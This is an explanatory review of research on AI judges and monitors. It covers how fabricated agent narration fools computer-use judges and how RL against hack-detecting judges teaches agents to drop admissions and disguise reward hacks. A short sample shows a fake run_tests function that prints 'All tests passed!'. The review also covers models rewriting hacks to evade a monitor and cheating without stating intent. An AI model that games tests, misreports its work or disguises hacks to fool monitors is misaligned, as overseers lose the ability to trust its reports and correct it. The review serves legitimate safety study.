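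None of these experiments shows how a named frontier model from 2026 responds to a false claim of success in a coding run. The closest evidence is from *Terminal Wrench*, in which GPT-5.4 rated the same hacks as less suspicious after the agent's admissions were edited out of the commentary. The agent's account therefore still influenced a 2026 model, but that model was looking for misconduct, and the edits removed true statements. A false "all tests passed" might have a larger effect on a judge of correctness, or almost none if the judge can run the tests itself.

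## Do judges of computer-use runs believe the agent's narration?

A judge of code can sometimes run the tests and ignore the agent's summary, but web and desktop runs often have no tests. If a user asks an agent to find a hotel package on a live booking site, no script contains the right answer, and the site may have changed by the time anyone checks. The judge then has to decide from the record of the run, which usually includes text the agent wrote about its own work.

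### What the judge sees

At each step, a computer-use agent receives a screenshot, writes a few sentences of narration about what it sees and intends, and then clicks, types or scrolls. Researchers usually call this narration a chain of thought, but many evaluations give it to the judge along with the screenshots and actions, so the judge can read it much as it would read comments in code.

Developers differ in what they give their judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares two existing judges. The judge from WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of the screenshots, but not the final answer, because the agent might have made it up.

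Narration is tempting evidence because a run can produce many screenshots, and they are hard to read. In *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long desktop tasks, the collected runs average 55 steps, each with its own screenshot. The record of a click may be only a pair of coordinates, such as `click(125, 61)`, so the researchers drew each action onto its screenshot for the judges. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of whether agents base their answers on what is on the screen, judges agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time when they worked from raw screenshots, and 89% to 97% of the time when a separate step had first extracted the relevant evidence. A judge can read narration such as "I've selected 30 March" without that extra step.

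Screenshots can also fail to show whether a run succeeded. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *VeriCUA* that a run can look successful even though the agent never saved its edits. Some benchmarks have scripts that inspect the final state of the machine, but these make mistakes too. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) audited the scripts of OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks. The audit found no failures among the runs that the scripts had passed, but one annotator found 37 successful runs that the scripts had rejected, and another found 35. In one such run, the agent had put a new column in position D of a spreadsheet, but the script checked only column C.

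### Changing only the narration

*Gaming the Judge* (January 2026) tested how much narration alone can change a judge's verdict. The researchers used 800 runs on 659 web tasks, 300 from the public collection AgentRewardBench and 500 of their own. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the agent's narration at every step, using only what the agent could have known by then, and left the actions and screenshots unchanged. Nine vision-language models (models that take images as well as text) then judged the runs. The rewriting doesn't change whether a run failed, so any rise in the share of failed runs that a judge passes must come from the new narration.

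In one run, the user wanted a hot spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, with breakfast and dinner. The agent clicked the wrong check-in date. This table paraphrases some of its steps:

| Step | Action | Original narration | Rewritten narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Click 31 March | It needs to select 30 March | It has selected 30 March, and the system has confirmed the date |
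| 7 | Click 1 April | It needs to correct the check-out date | Both dates are set, for a stay from 30 March to 2 April |
| 9 | Filter for breakfast | It will filter for breakfast | The filter has worked and narrowed the results |
| 21 | Stop | The cheapest package is a certain twin room | It has found the exact package, with the correct dates |

Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the original run as a failure because of the check-in date. It marked the rewritten run as a success on the grounds that the agent had applied the required filters.

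The original narration didn't match the click either, since the agent wrote that it needed 30 March and then chose the 31st. But the narration only stated a plan, so the judge still had to check what the agent did next. The rewritten version turned the plan into a report, which seemed to settle what the agent had done.

The researchers tried five rewriting strategies:

- *Competence boosting* makes the agent sound confident and in control, without adding any claims.
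- *Reflective reasoning* makes it sound slow and careful, also without adding claims.
- *Progress fabrication* reports successes that never happened, as in the Beppu run.
- *Environment blaming* invents slow pages or confusing layouts to excuse odd actions.
- *Task reinterpretation* subtly redefines the task so that the agent's actions seem to fulfil it.

Even a change of tone could reverse a verdict. One task asked for the highest price paid for a high-rise apartment in San Francisco's Mission Bay in 2021. The agent found only the sale of an office complex, recognised that this wasn't an apartment, and ended by asking whether to keep searching. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, changed its verdict to a pass after competence boosting, although the user still had no answer.

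### How far the verdicts moved

Fabricating progress raised the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that a judge passes, by 20 to 30 percentage points for both GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, a small open model. Changing only the style typically added 5 to 10 points, and reflective reasoning had the least effect.

The published rates are consistent with a set of 360 failed and 440 successful runs. If those counts are right, GPT-4o judged 105 of the failed runs successful with their original narration and about 203, more than half, with narration describing made-up progress.

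The more robust judges' false positive rates rose by fewer points, but from much lower starting rates. Environment blaming raised o4-mini's rate by 7.5 percentage points, from 6.4% to about 14%, so it passed more than twice as many failed runs. The study's headline figure, an increase of up to 90%, is also relative, not a rise of 90 percentage points.

A judge's accuracy on honest runs doesn't predict how often fabricated progress will mislead it, so a developer who chooses by accuracy could easily pick a vulnerable judge. GLM-4.1V and Claude Sonnet 4 had almost the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on the original runs (0.857 and 0.855). But progress fabrication raised GLM's false positive rate by at least 20 points and Claude's by about 7.5.

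Difficulty reading screenshots explains only part of the problem. Progress fabrication raised GPT-4o's FPR by 27.3 points with screenshots and still raised it by 17.5 points when written captions replaced them. GPT-4o therefore accepted claims that conflicted with plain text, much as other judges accepted false comments in code.

In a smaller live test, two GPT-5-mini agents attempted 50 web tasks and wrote their own narration. The researchers told one to describe problems plainly and the other to write confidently and present any problem as minor. The agents' true success rates were nearly identical. As judges, GLM-4.1V overestimated the confident agent's success rate by 19.6 percentage points and GPT-4o overestimated it by 22.9.

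Confident narration can't account for that whole gap, because these judges also pass many failed runs with ordinary narration (29% for GPT-4o and 31% for GLM in the main experiment). But they rated the confident agent substantially higher than the plain one. The live test is also less controlled than the rewriting experiment, since an instruction about tone can change what an agent does as well as what it writes.

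### Defences and their cost

The cheapest defence is a warning. The researchers told the judge to base its decision on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. This reduced the damage from progress fabrication but didn't eliminate it:

| Judge | FPR with original narration | Rise from invented progress | Rise when the judge has the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
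| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.9% | 36 points | 32 points |

A WebJudge-style checklist of key points also helped some judges, but less consistently. Taking a majority vote among repeated judgments did little against invented progress, which still raised GPT-4o's false positive rate by about 93% of its original value with 4 votes and about 84% with 32. Voting removes random errors, but a judge that regularly accepts a false claim will accept it in most of its votes.

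The more effective defences made judges reject more successful runs. Strongly warning the judge or removing the narration made it up to 30% to 40% less likely to reverse a correct verdict of failure, but also lowered the share of real successes it recognised by 10 to 20 percentage points. In a set with 440 successes, a ten-point drop means 44 more good runs wrongly rejected. The warning reduced GPT-4o's false passes by about nine points, or some 32 of the 360 failed runs. If GPT-4o's recognition of real successes also fell by 10 to 20 points, the warning caused more errors than it prevented.

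Removing honest narration also lowered the share of successes that o4-mini recognised by about 13 points, and precision hardly improved for any judge. The researchers think judges often can't interpret the actions without the agent's explanation. They conclude that these defences mostly make a judge stricter, without making it much better at telling real progress from invented progress.

### What the experiment leaves open

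Researchers had this narration written to mislead, and no agent learned to write it, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn such wording when a judge sets their reward. The rewriting prompt also describes each run as failed, so apparently only failed runs received the flattering text, whereas an agent that habitually boasted would do so in successful runs too.

Wrong labels could distort the starting rates, but they can't easily explain the rise, because each judge saw the same actions and screenshots both times. GPT-5 decided which of the 500 new runs had succeeded, and its verdicts matched one human annotator's on all 50 tasks checked. This is weak evidence that GPT-5 recognises good runs, because the published scores imply that no more than four of those 50 runs succeeded.

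A more serious limitation is that all nine judges date from 2024 or 2025. The models with stronger visual reasoning, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were least swayed by the agent's narration, which is some reason to expect newer judges to do better.

### Newer judges on longer runs

On unaltered runs, the best recent judges come close to human agreement about whether an agent finished its work. Wang and colleagues divided 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, such as adding a chart to a workbook, and had people label every step. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging each run in a single request, was right about whether the agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for human reviewers working independently.

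It did much worse on other questions. The scores here are macro-F1, which gives "yes" and "no" answers equal weight even if one is rare:

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal possible in this environment? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

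People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.1%. Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is more subjective. Narration might also contribute to the gap, because an agent that keeps trying tends to write as if the goal were achievable, but they didn't test this.

Small errors also add up over a long run. If mistakes were independent, a judge that is right about 94.1% of subgoals would make no mistakes in about 58% of nine-subgoal runs, compared with 67% for the human reviewers. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult runs, so the real percentages should be higher.

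The judge's prompt included the agent's reasoning at every step, so the 94.1% figure was measured with ordinary narration. If the narration were false, the figure could fall sharply or barely change. Testing a 2026 judge on the same runs, with the narration rewritten to be false, would show which happens for that judge.

Other recent work also finds that agreement depends on the question. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a model that filters runs for training data agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) asked GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model whether the agent, the scoring script or the task was at fault in each of 150 recorded failures. Both models saw the reasoning, actions and screenshots but disagreed on 74 of the runs.

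A newer model can also make a judge stricter without making it much more accurate. Rosset and colleagues ran the two older judges with GPT-5.2 and compared them with their own Universal Verifier on two sets of human-labelled web runs.

| Judge | Model | Failed runs passed (140 runs) | Successes rejected (140 runs) | Failed runs passed (106 runs) | Successes rejected (106 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
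| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer, while WebJudge doesn't. When both used the same model, WebVoyager's judge passed only slightly more failed runs. WebJudge rejected more successful runs, perhaps because the final answer is often what the user asked for and WebJudge doesn't see it.

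The Universal Verifier scores each run twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots, and looks for discrepancies. Where the screenshots conflict with the agent's account, the screenshots take precedence. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%. The 8% in the table is a fairer estimate of the verifier's false positive rate than the 1%, because the 1% comes from the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues used to develop the system.

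People also give plausible runs too much credit. Annotators of the 106-run set first judged each run on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded normal, then found that none of them appeared in the screenshots. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but errors like this one are easy to confirm.

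Sun and colleagues go further and let the verifier inspect the machine after the run. They class the agent's completion message as "asserted" evidence, which can suggest where to look but can't by itself show that the agent met a requirement. A saved file or a database record counts as "attested" evidence.

On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, an ordinary judge running on Gemini 3 Flash passed 15.4% of failed runs and recognised 69.7% of successes. Sun and colleagues' verifier, using the same model, passed 7.7% and recognised 87.9%. It improved both measures, whereas a warning would have improved one and worsened the other. Access to the phone wasn't enough by itself, since a simpler program that checked the phone's state once still passed 16.9% of failed runs. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the verifier passed 13.9% of failed runs, down from 27.9%, but recognised slightly fewer successes,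 71.3% against 75.0%. In both sets, it gave no verdict on about a fifth of the runs. The researchers counted those as failures, which accounts for some of the reduction in false passes.

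## What does an agent learn when a judge that reads its visible writing sets its reward?

A separate model wrote the flattering narration in *Gaming the Judge*, but an agent can also learn to write that way through training. When a judge's score is the reward, training makes wording that raises the score more common, whether or not the work improves.

### One score for every token

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. Each attempt gets a reward *r*, and its advantage is

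*A* = (*r* − *mean*) / *standard deviation*

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

In the simplest version, which scores only the finished attempt, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. The code, the comment above it, the closing summary and any hidden chain of thought all become more or less likely together, which is one way a reward for visible writing could also change private reasoning. According to *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), GRPO reliably reinforces or suppresses whole attempts but can't identify the tokens responsible for the result.

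Comparing many attempts partly makes up for this. If a comment appears as often in high-scoring attempts as in low-scoring ones, the training updates that make it more or less likely roughly cancel out. But a comment that appears mostly in high-scoring attempts becomes more common, even if it did nothing to raise the score.

GRPO limits how far one update can move the probability of a token, and it penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. These limits mostly slow the change. The method also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a penalty has less effect on each token of a long attempt than of a short one.

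*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each step. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. A commit message in the last step of a run would get only that step's score, but a comment in the first edit would still get credit or blame for every later step.

### Four attempts that all cheat

Suppose the date-parser agent hard-codes 29 February 2024 in all four of its attempts. Each attempt earns a reward of 0.5 for code that runs and 3 for passing the tests, and loses 3 if a judge flags it as a hack. The example is invented, but the reward amounts come from an experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026).

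In two attempts, the agent writes the honest comment from the original run, and the judge catches the hack. In the other two, it correctly writes that 29 February is valid because 2024 is a leap year, and the judge accepts the code.

| Attempt | Code | Comment | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hard-coded date | "Hard-coded to get test_leap_day passing" | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | Hard-coded date | The same | 0.5 | −1 |
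| 3 | Hard-coded date | "2024 is a leap year, so 29 February is valid" | 3.5 | +1 |
| 4 | Hard-coded date | The same | 3.5 | +1 |

The mean reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The hard-coded lines appear in all four attempts, so the two increases in their probability cancel the two decreases. The comments differ between attempts, so the admission becomes less likely and the innocent explanation more likely. After enough updates like this one, the agent cheats as often as before but no longer admits it.

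Because the agent writes the comment before the code, training also makes it more likely to hard-code the date after an innocent comment and less likely to do so after a comment that admits it.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive or even knowing about the judge. Its comments vary at random from one attempt to the next, and training reinforces the ones that earn higher reward.

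### Adding honest attempts

Suppose the group also contains two honest attempts to repair the leap-year rule. An honest attempt earns 3.5 if it works and 0.5 if it doesn't, unless the judge flags it by mistake. The last column adds up the advantages of the four cheating attempts, as a rough measure of how strongly training pushes for or against cheating.

| Honest attempts | Each admitted cheat | Each disguised cheat | Each honest attempt | All four cheats |
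|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | +1 | | 0 |
| Both work | −1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 | −1.41 |
| One works | −1 | +1 | +1 and −1 | 0 |
| Both fail | −0.71 | +1.41 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

Training discourages cheating overall when both honest attempts work, although a disguised cheat still does as well as a real repair. If both fail, training encourages cheating, and an honest failure does as badly as an admitted cheat. A disguised cheat does better than an admitted one in every row.

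A judge that caught all four cheats would remove that difference. If one honest attempt worked and the other failed, the working repair would get +2.24 and every other attempt −0.45, so the agent would gain nothing by disguising a cheat. But if the group contained only cheats and the judge caught them all, every attempt would get the same reward and the agent would learn nothing from the scores.

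### Training against a judge that looks for hacks

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The model wrote 16 separate answers to each problem, without a chain of thought or tools. It could solve about 20% of the problems at the start.

According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. If the model's answer defined its own `run_tests()`, that version replaced the real one, and a wrong solution could pass. The untrained model almost never did this. In the team's earlier version of the experiment, *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. But when Wong and colleagues trained the model without monitoring for hacks, it learned to hack in all ten runs, each with the problems in a different order.

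They then added a judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, also without reasoning. The judge read each answer and scored it from 0 to 10 for signs of hacking, and the model lost 3 points of reward if the score was above a threshold. They told the judge how the tests worked but didn't mention the loophole. They also told it not to treat comments, explanations or justifications as faithful, and to focus on what the code did. On a separate set of answers, the judge flagged 67.3% of hacks and 3.5% of honest answers.

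Most runs still ended in hacking. Wong and colleagues counted a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers during training, or if the model had stopped producing serious answers. The trained models solved slightly more problems than the original model, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole.

### How the hacks changed

To find out what the judge was missing, Wong and colleagues had a language model read answers from the training runs and suggest traits that might matter. Another model checked for each trait in answers from around the time hacking began to rise sharply. The table compares hacks from runs with and without the judge. In the table, *r* is the correlation between a trait's presence in a hack and the judge catching that hack, so a negative value means the judge missed hacks with the trait more often.

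| Trait | *r* | Hacks without the judge | Hacks with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation section after the code | −0.03 | 5% | 29% |
| Test printouts with labels such as "Example 1:" | −0.03 | 5% | 21% |
| Printed claim that all tests passed | −0.04 | 0% | 2% |
| Comments, as a share of the code | −0.12 | 33% | 26% |
| Long comments narrating the strategy | +0.05 | 15% | 34% |
| Paragraph after the code hedging about its quality | +0.14 | 12% | 3% |
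| Comments admitting broken, unfinished or inefficient code | +0.17 | 42% | 6% |

The four-attempt example predicts two of these changes: explanations became more common, and admissions nearly disappeared. Admissions have the strongest link with being caught of any trait Wong and colleagues list.

The labelled printouts are harder to classify, because they are part of the hack as well as part of the writing. An invented version might look like this:

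```python
def run_tests():
    print("Example 1:", Solution().minCost([2, 3]))
    print("All tests passed!")
```

The function replaces the real tests and never checks an answer, so any code that runs will pass. But it looks like a test, and its output reads like a test report. A judge told to ignore comments would still have to notice that the function prints results without comparing them to anything.

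Comments as a whole don't fit the prediction. The judge was worse at catching hacks in which comments made up more of the code, so training should have increased their share, but it fell from 33% to 26%. Long narrative comments became more than twice as common, even though the judge was slightly better at catching hacks that contained them.

### How much the wording mattered

The correlations are small. The exact correlation for the explanation section is −0.033, which means the judge caught hacks with an explanation less often than hacks without one, by under four percentage points. Wong and colleagues tested 70 traits and measures, and 37 had correlations unlikely to be due to chance, when only three or four would be expected by chance. But answers from the same run resemble one another, so the significance tests are only approximate.

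A small correlation can reflect a large difference when a trait is rare. Only 5.6% of hacks in the judged runs contained an admission, so a correlation of 0.17 means the judge's catch rate may have been up to 37 percentage points higher for those hacks than for the rest. An agent that stopped admitting its hacks would therefore gain much more than one that added an explanation.

Admissions may also have fallen because the judge's penalty kept the code tidier, leaving less to admit. Such comments appeared in 5.6% of answers in the judged runs, close to the 7.4% in runs without the loophole, but in 42% in the runs without a judge. Models in those runs may have written sloppy, half-finished code because nothing depended on it once they had replaced the tests, and their comments may have described that code accurately. The category is also loose, since its examples include the comment "The code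 is complete."

The full list of traits weakens the case further. If the model was learning wording that the judge missed, traits with negative correlations should have become more common and traits with positive ones less common. Wong and colleagues list 24 traits with significant correlations, and only 12 moved in the expected direction, as chance would predict. Some traits probably changed only because they tend to appear with others that did. The hacks in judged runs clearly looked different, but we know much less about which differences helped them get past the judge.

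A comparison with artificial monitors is better evidence that the judge's errors had a pattern the model could exploit. Wong and colleagues made these monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that they were right 90% or 70% of the time. The model could not exploit them by changing its wording, because their mistakes did not depend on the answer. These monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as the real judge, even when they were less accurate than the judge had been before training.

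The earlier experiment suggests that a different kind of monitor may teach different writing. In one run, the monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.5 compared 500 hacks that the probe missed with 500 it caught, and found that the missed ones contained more expressions of uncertainty and more comments, including comments that misdescribed the code. Hacks under the judge, by contrast, contained fewer admissions. Wong and colleagues treat this as speculative because it comes from a single run and a model's summary of it.

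### Other judges and judges that reason

Wong and colleagues tested whether the model had learned only the quirks of its training judge by trying three judges it had never faced. They used three of the ten runs, in which the training judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%. Accuracy also fell for the new judges, by 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1, which suggests that the model had learned more than one judge's quirks. With only three runs, the margins of error are wide, and the fall for Kimi could be anywhere from 14% to 51%. Even so, a developer who trains with one judge and checks the results with another could easily miss the problem.

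By the end of training, letting the judge reason before it answered had made Qwen3-235B more accurate but GLM 5.1 less accurate. With reasoning, GLM more often missed hacks whose comments explained or justified replacing the tests. Reasoning at length about an excuse may make a judge more likely to accept it, though Wong and colleagues didn't test why this happened.

The improvement with Qwen didn't come from resistance to explanations. The correlation between an explanation section and the hack being caught went from −0.03 without reasoning to −0.09 with it, and the share of hacks with labelled printouts rose from 21% to 32%.

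### When hacking pays

Whether the model hacks also depends on what honest work earns. A successful hack earns 3.5 if the judge misses it and 0.5 if the judge catches it. If the judge misses a share *m* of hacks, the average is

*hack* = 0.5 + 3*m*

An honest answer earns 0.5 for running and another 3 if it is correct, and loses 3 if the judge flags it by mistake. If the model solves a share *s* of problems and the judge flags a share *f* of honest answers,

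*honest* = 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*

Hacking therefore pays when *m* is greater than *s* − *f*. Wong and colleagues work through the case of a monitor that is right 90% of the time, with the model solving about 35% of problems when hacking takes off. Hacking earns 0.8 and honest work about 1.25, so hacking doesn't pay until the monitor misses more than 25% of hacks. (They describe the penalty as falling on 10% of correct attempts, but the figure of 1.25 requires it to fall on 10% of all honest attempts. If it fell only on correct ones, honest work would earn about 1.45 and the limit would be about 31%.)

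The same sum can be done for the four real judges, using their error rates before training and a 35% solve rate:

| Judge | Hacks missed | Honest answers flagged | Hacking pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 32.7% | 3.5% | 31.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 33.0% | 4.2% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 15.8% | 11.1% | 23.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |

By this estimate, with Qwen3-235B as the judge, hacking already brought slightly more reward than not hacking before the model had learned to evade the judge. At the start of training, when the model solved only 20% of problems, the limit was 16.5%, and the judge missed about twice that share of hacks. Some runs might therefore have ended in hacking even if the model had never changed its explanations. The fall in the judge's accuracy increased the advantage of hacking.

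The sum of a judge's initial error rates doesn't fully predict how training turns out. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3-235B started with almost the same error rates, but models trained against GLM 5.1 ended up solving 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3-235B. Stronger judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, so a developer can't choose well between two judges from a test done beforehand.

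Averages across problems also obscure where cheating has the greatest advantage. GRPO compares answers to the same problem. On a problem that the model never solves, honest answers earn at most 0.5, while a hack that the monitor misses 10% of the time still earns 0.8 on average. *Steering RL Training* describes a run in which hacking spread this way despite a monitor with 90% accuracy. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered a hack's average reward to −0.1.

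With a larger penalty, mistakes also lower the reward more. With a penalty of 3, an honest answer that is wrong and wrongly flagged earns −2.5, while an empty answer earns 0. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to a probe's score, 40% of runs gave up in this way. They collapsed into answers with little for a monitor to flag, such as a single line that returned the input or a program that printed "Hello, world!".

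### What reduced hacking

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. When the model could solve 49% of the problems at the start, six of ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking, compared with all ten on the hard set. Hacking also began about 70 steps later than on the hard set.

The advantage formula may explain this. Suppose one of 16 answers is an undetected hack. If the other 15 are honest failures, the hack's advantage is +3.87, and training strongly reinforces it. If eight of the others are correct, its advantage is +0.88. If all 15 are correct, every answer has the same reward, so the hack's advantage is zero.

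Catching more hacks also helped, even when it meant more false alarms. Wong and colleagues lowered the judge's threshold, used a stronger judge and added easier tasks in two other settings. In a medical setting, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in a biography-writing setting it could score well by inventing facts. The original judge had reduced hacking only somewhat in the medical setting and not at all in the biographies. With all three changes, hacking in the medical setting fell to the level of models trained without the loophole, and the judge fully suppressed it in the biographies.

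Removing detected hacks from training was less reliable than penalising them. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack, four of ten runs ended in hacking. They counted an answer as a hack only if the model had replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests.

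These results come from one small model writing single answers. The model wrote no commit messages or scratch files and had no chain of thought in which to plan an evasion. Wong and colleagues point out that larger models may find subtler disguises. Larger models may also solve more problems honestly and have less to gain from hacking.

### Rewarding convincing answers

Wong and colleagues' judge could only reduce the agent's reward. When a judge instead decides whether the work is correct, its approval is the whole reward, so the agent has more to gain from writing a good account of its work. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers can compare the judge's verdict with the true answer.

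Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as its judge. The judge saw the model's visible solution but not its chain of thought. Accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined, but the reward kept rising, so a developer without the true answers would not have seen the decline. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

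Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer, but critics can also learn to write what a judge favours. In early experiments with no word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The critic's reward depended only on persuading the judge, so a padded objection that succeeded earned as much as a sound one.

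In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3 models judge their own answers to school mathematics problems, then trained them to prefer the answers they had accepted. Zhou used preference training on pairs of answers instead of GRPO, and a short answer format kept accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted (the false positive rate) rose from 65% to 91%.

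A control run makes it fairly clear that the judge's approval caused this. When Zhou kept everything else the same but rewarded answers that matched the true solution, the judge's overestimate barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points.

These wrong answers were neatly laid out but had mistakes in the arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than the earlier wrong answers that had passed. So training against a judge produces whatever the judge accepts, which included longer explanations in Wong and colleagues' experiment and was a tidy wrong answer in Zhou's. In both studies, the changes also affected judges from other model families. In Zhou's, Llama's false positive rate rose from 48% to 57% and Gemma's from 76% to 92%.

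Zhou also shows why task difficulty matters. The judge's pass rate can't exceed 100%, so it can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong. When the model could reason step by step and got 84% right, the judge overstated its accuracy by only about nine points after training. As in the LeetCode runs, a model that can usually do the task has little to gain from only appearing to do it.

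Training for persuasion alone gives similar results. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for persuading another model about cases from the Old Bailey, the London criminal court. The model learned effective but dishonest shortcuts, and training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Telling it which strategies were acceptable, or first training it on clean examples, gave only fragile protection while the reward depended on persuasion alone.

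### Three rewards and their lessons

Developers accidentally penalise an agent for admitting hacks if their judge catches mainly the hacks that the agent admits. The table compares this with rewarding a convincing account and with penalising the hack regardless of what the agent writes about it.

| What the reward does | What the agent learns to do | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards a convincing account | Accuracy stalls or falls while the score rises. **Observed** in mathematics by Kenton and colleagues and by Zhou. | More convincing wrong answers. **Observed** in mathematics by Zhou. False claims of success in coding runs: **inferred**. |
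| Penalises hacks mainly when the agent admits them | It keeps hacking. **Inferred** from the four-attempt example. Most of Wong and colleagues' judged runs fit, but their judge missed hacks for other reasons too. | Fewer admissions and more innocent explanations. **Observed** as a difference between runs with and without a judge; that the penalty on admissions caused it is **inferred**. |
| Penalises the hack however the agent describes it | It stops hacking. **Observed** in *Steering RL Training*, with a penalty based on the true labels. | No reason to prefer a disguise to an admission. **Inferred**. |

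The result in the last row comes from three runs, in which hacking stayed at about 0% and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. *Steering RL Training* doesn't report whether the comments in those runs stayed honest.

If an admitted hack and a disguised one lose the same amount of reward, the agent should in theory keep admitting the few hacks that remain, because the reward gives it no reason to prefer either comment. Admissions would still become rarer, because they mostly accompany hacks and the agent would be hacking less. A developer who saw fewer admissions would therefore need to check the code to know whether the agent was hacking less or just admitting it less.

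## Does grading visible writing also change an agent's private reasoning?

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a judge's score changes the probability of everything the agent wrote in an attempt, including thoughts the judge never saw. This is a problem for developers, such as OpenAI, that leave the chain of thought ungraded so that it stays candid.

Anthropic describes a similar policy in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. With two exceptions, the company doesn't train against monitors that read the chain of thought or the model's activations. It also monitors training for reward hacking but doesn't use that monitor in the reward.

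An experiment in the report suggests why. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks that this monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough for Anthropic to rate it a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that level. Training wouldn't normally show the model a monitor's reasoning, but it allows far more than 50 attempts.

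### Reasoning outside the thinking block

Such a policy protects only the thinking block, and an agent can reason elsewhere. Ronacher's older models put their thoughts in shell commands, and a prompt used to train DeepSeek-V3.2 tells the model to do its internal reasoning in Python. If a judge reads those commands, it grades the model's reasoning even though the developer has hidden the thinking block.

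If the date-parser agent runs with thinking switched off and decides on its shortcut while writing a comment, penalizing that comment directly penalizes its reasoning. With thinking switched on, the penalty could still change the chain of thought, but only indirectly, an effect called spillover.

A related problem, according to Anthropic's report, is that Mythos Preview occasionally writes text resembling its private thinking in messages to users. Training on those messages may make the thinking itself more user-friendly, and the thinking may then reveal less of what the model hides elsewhere.

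Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that grading visible writing matters more than Anthropic's accidental grading of the chain of thought. He thinks Claude models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, largely because Claude doesn't strongly distinguish thinking from output and sometimes thinks in the output. But the two companies' models differ in many other ways, so comparing their chains of thought can't settle the question.

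### Penalising the thoughts themselves

Baker and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a developer grades the chain of thought. They told an agent not to edit the tests. One version of the agent earned reward just by passing them. The other did too, but it lost reward when a GPT-4o monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought.

The penalty helped at first, but with more training the agent learned to cheat without stating its intention. The penalty prevented some cheating, but most continued, and the monitor's recall, which was high without the penalty, fell to nearly zero.

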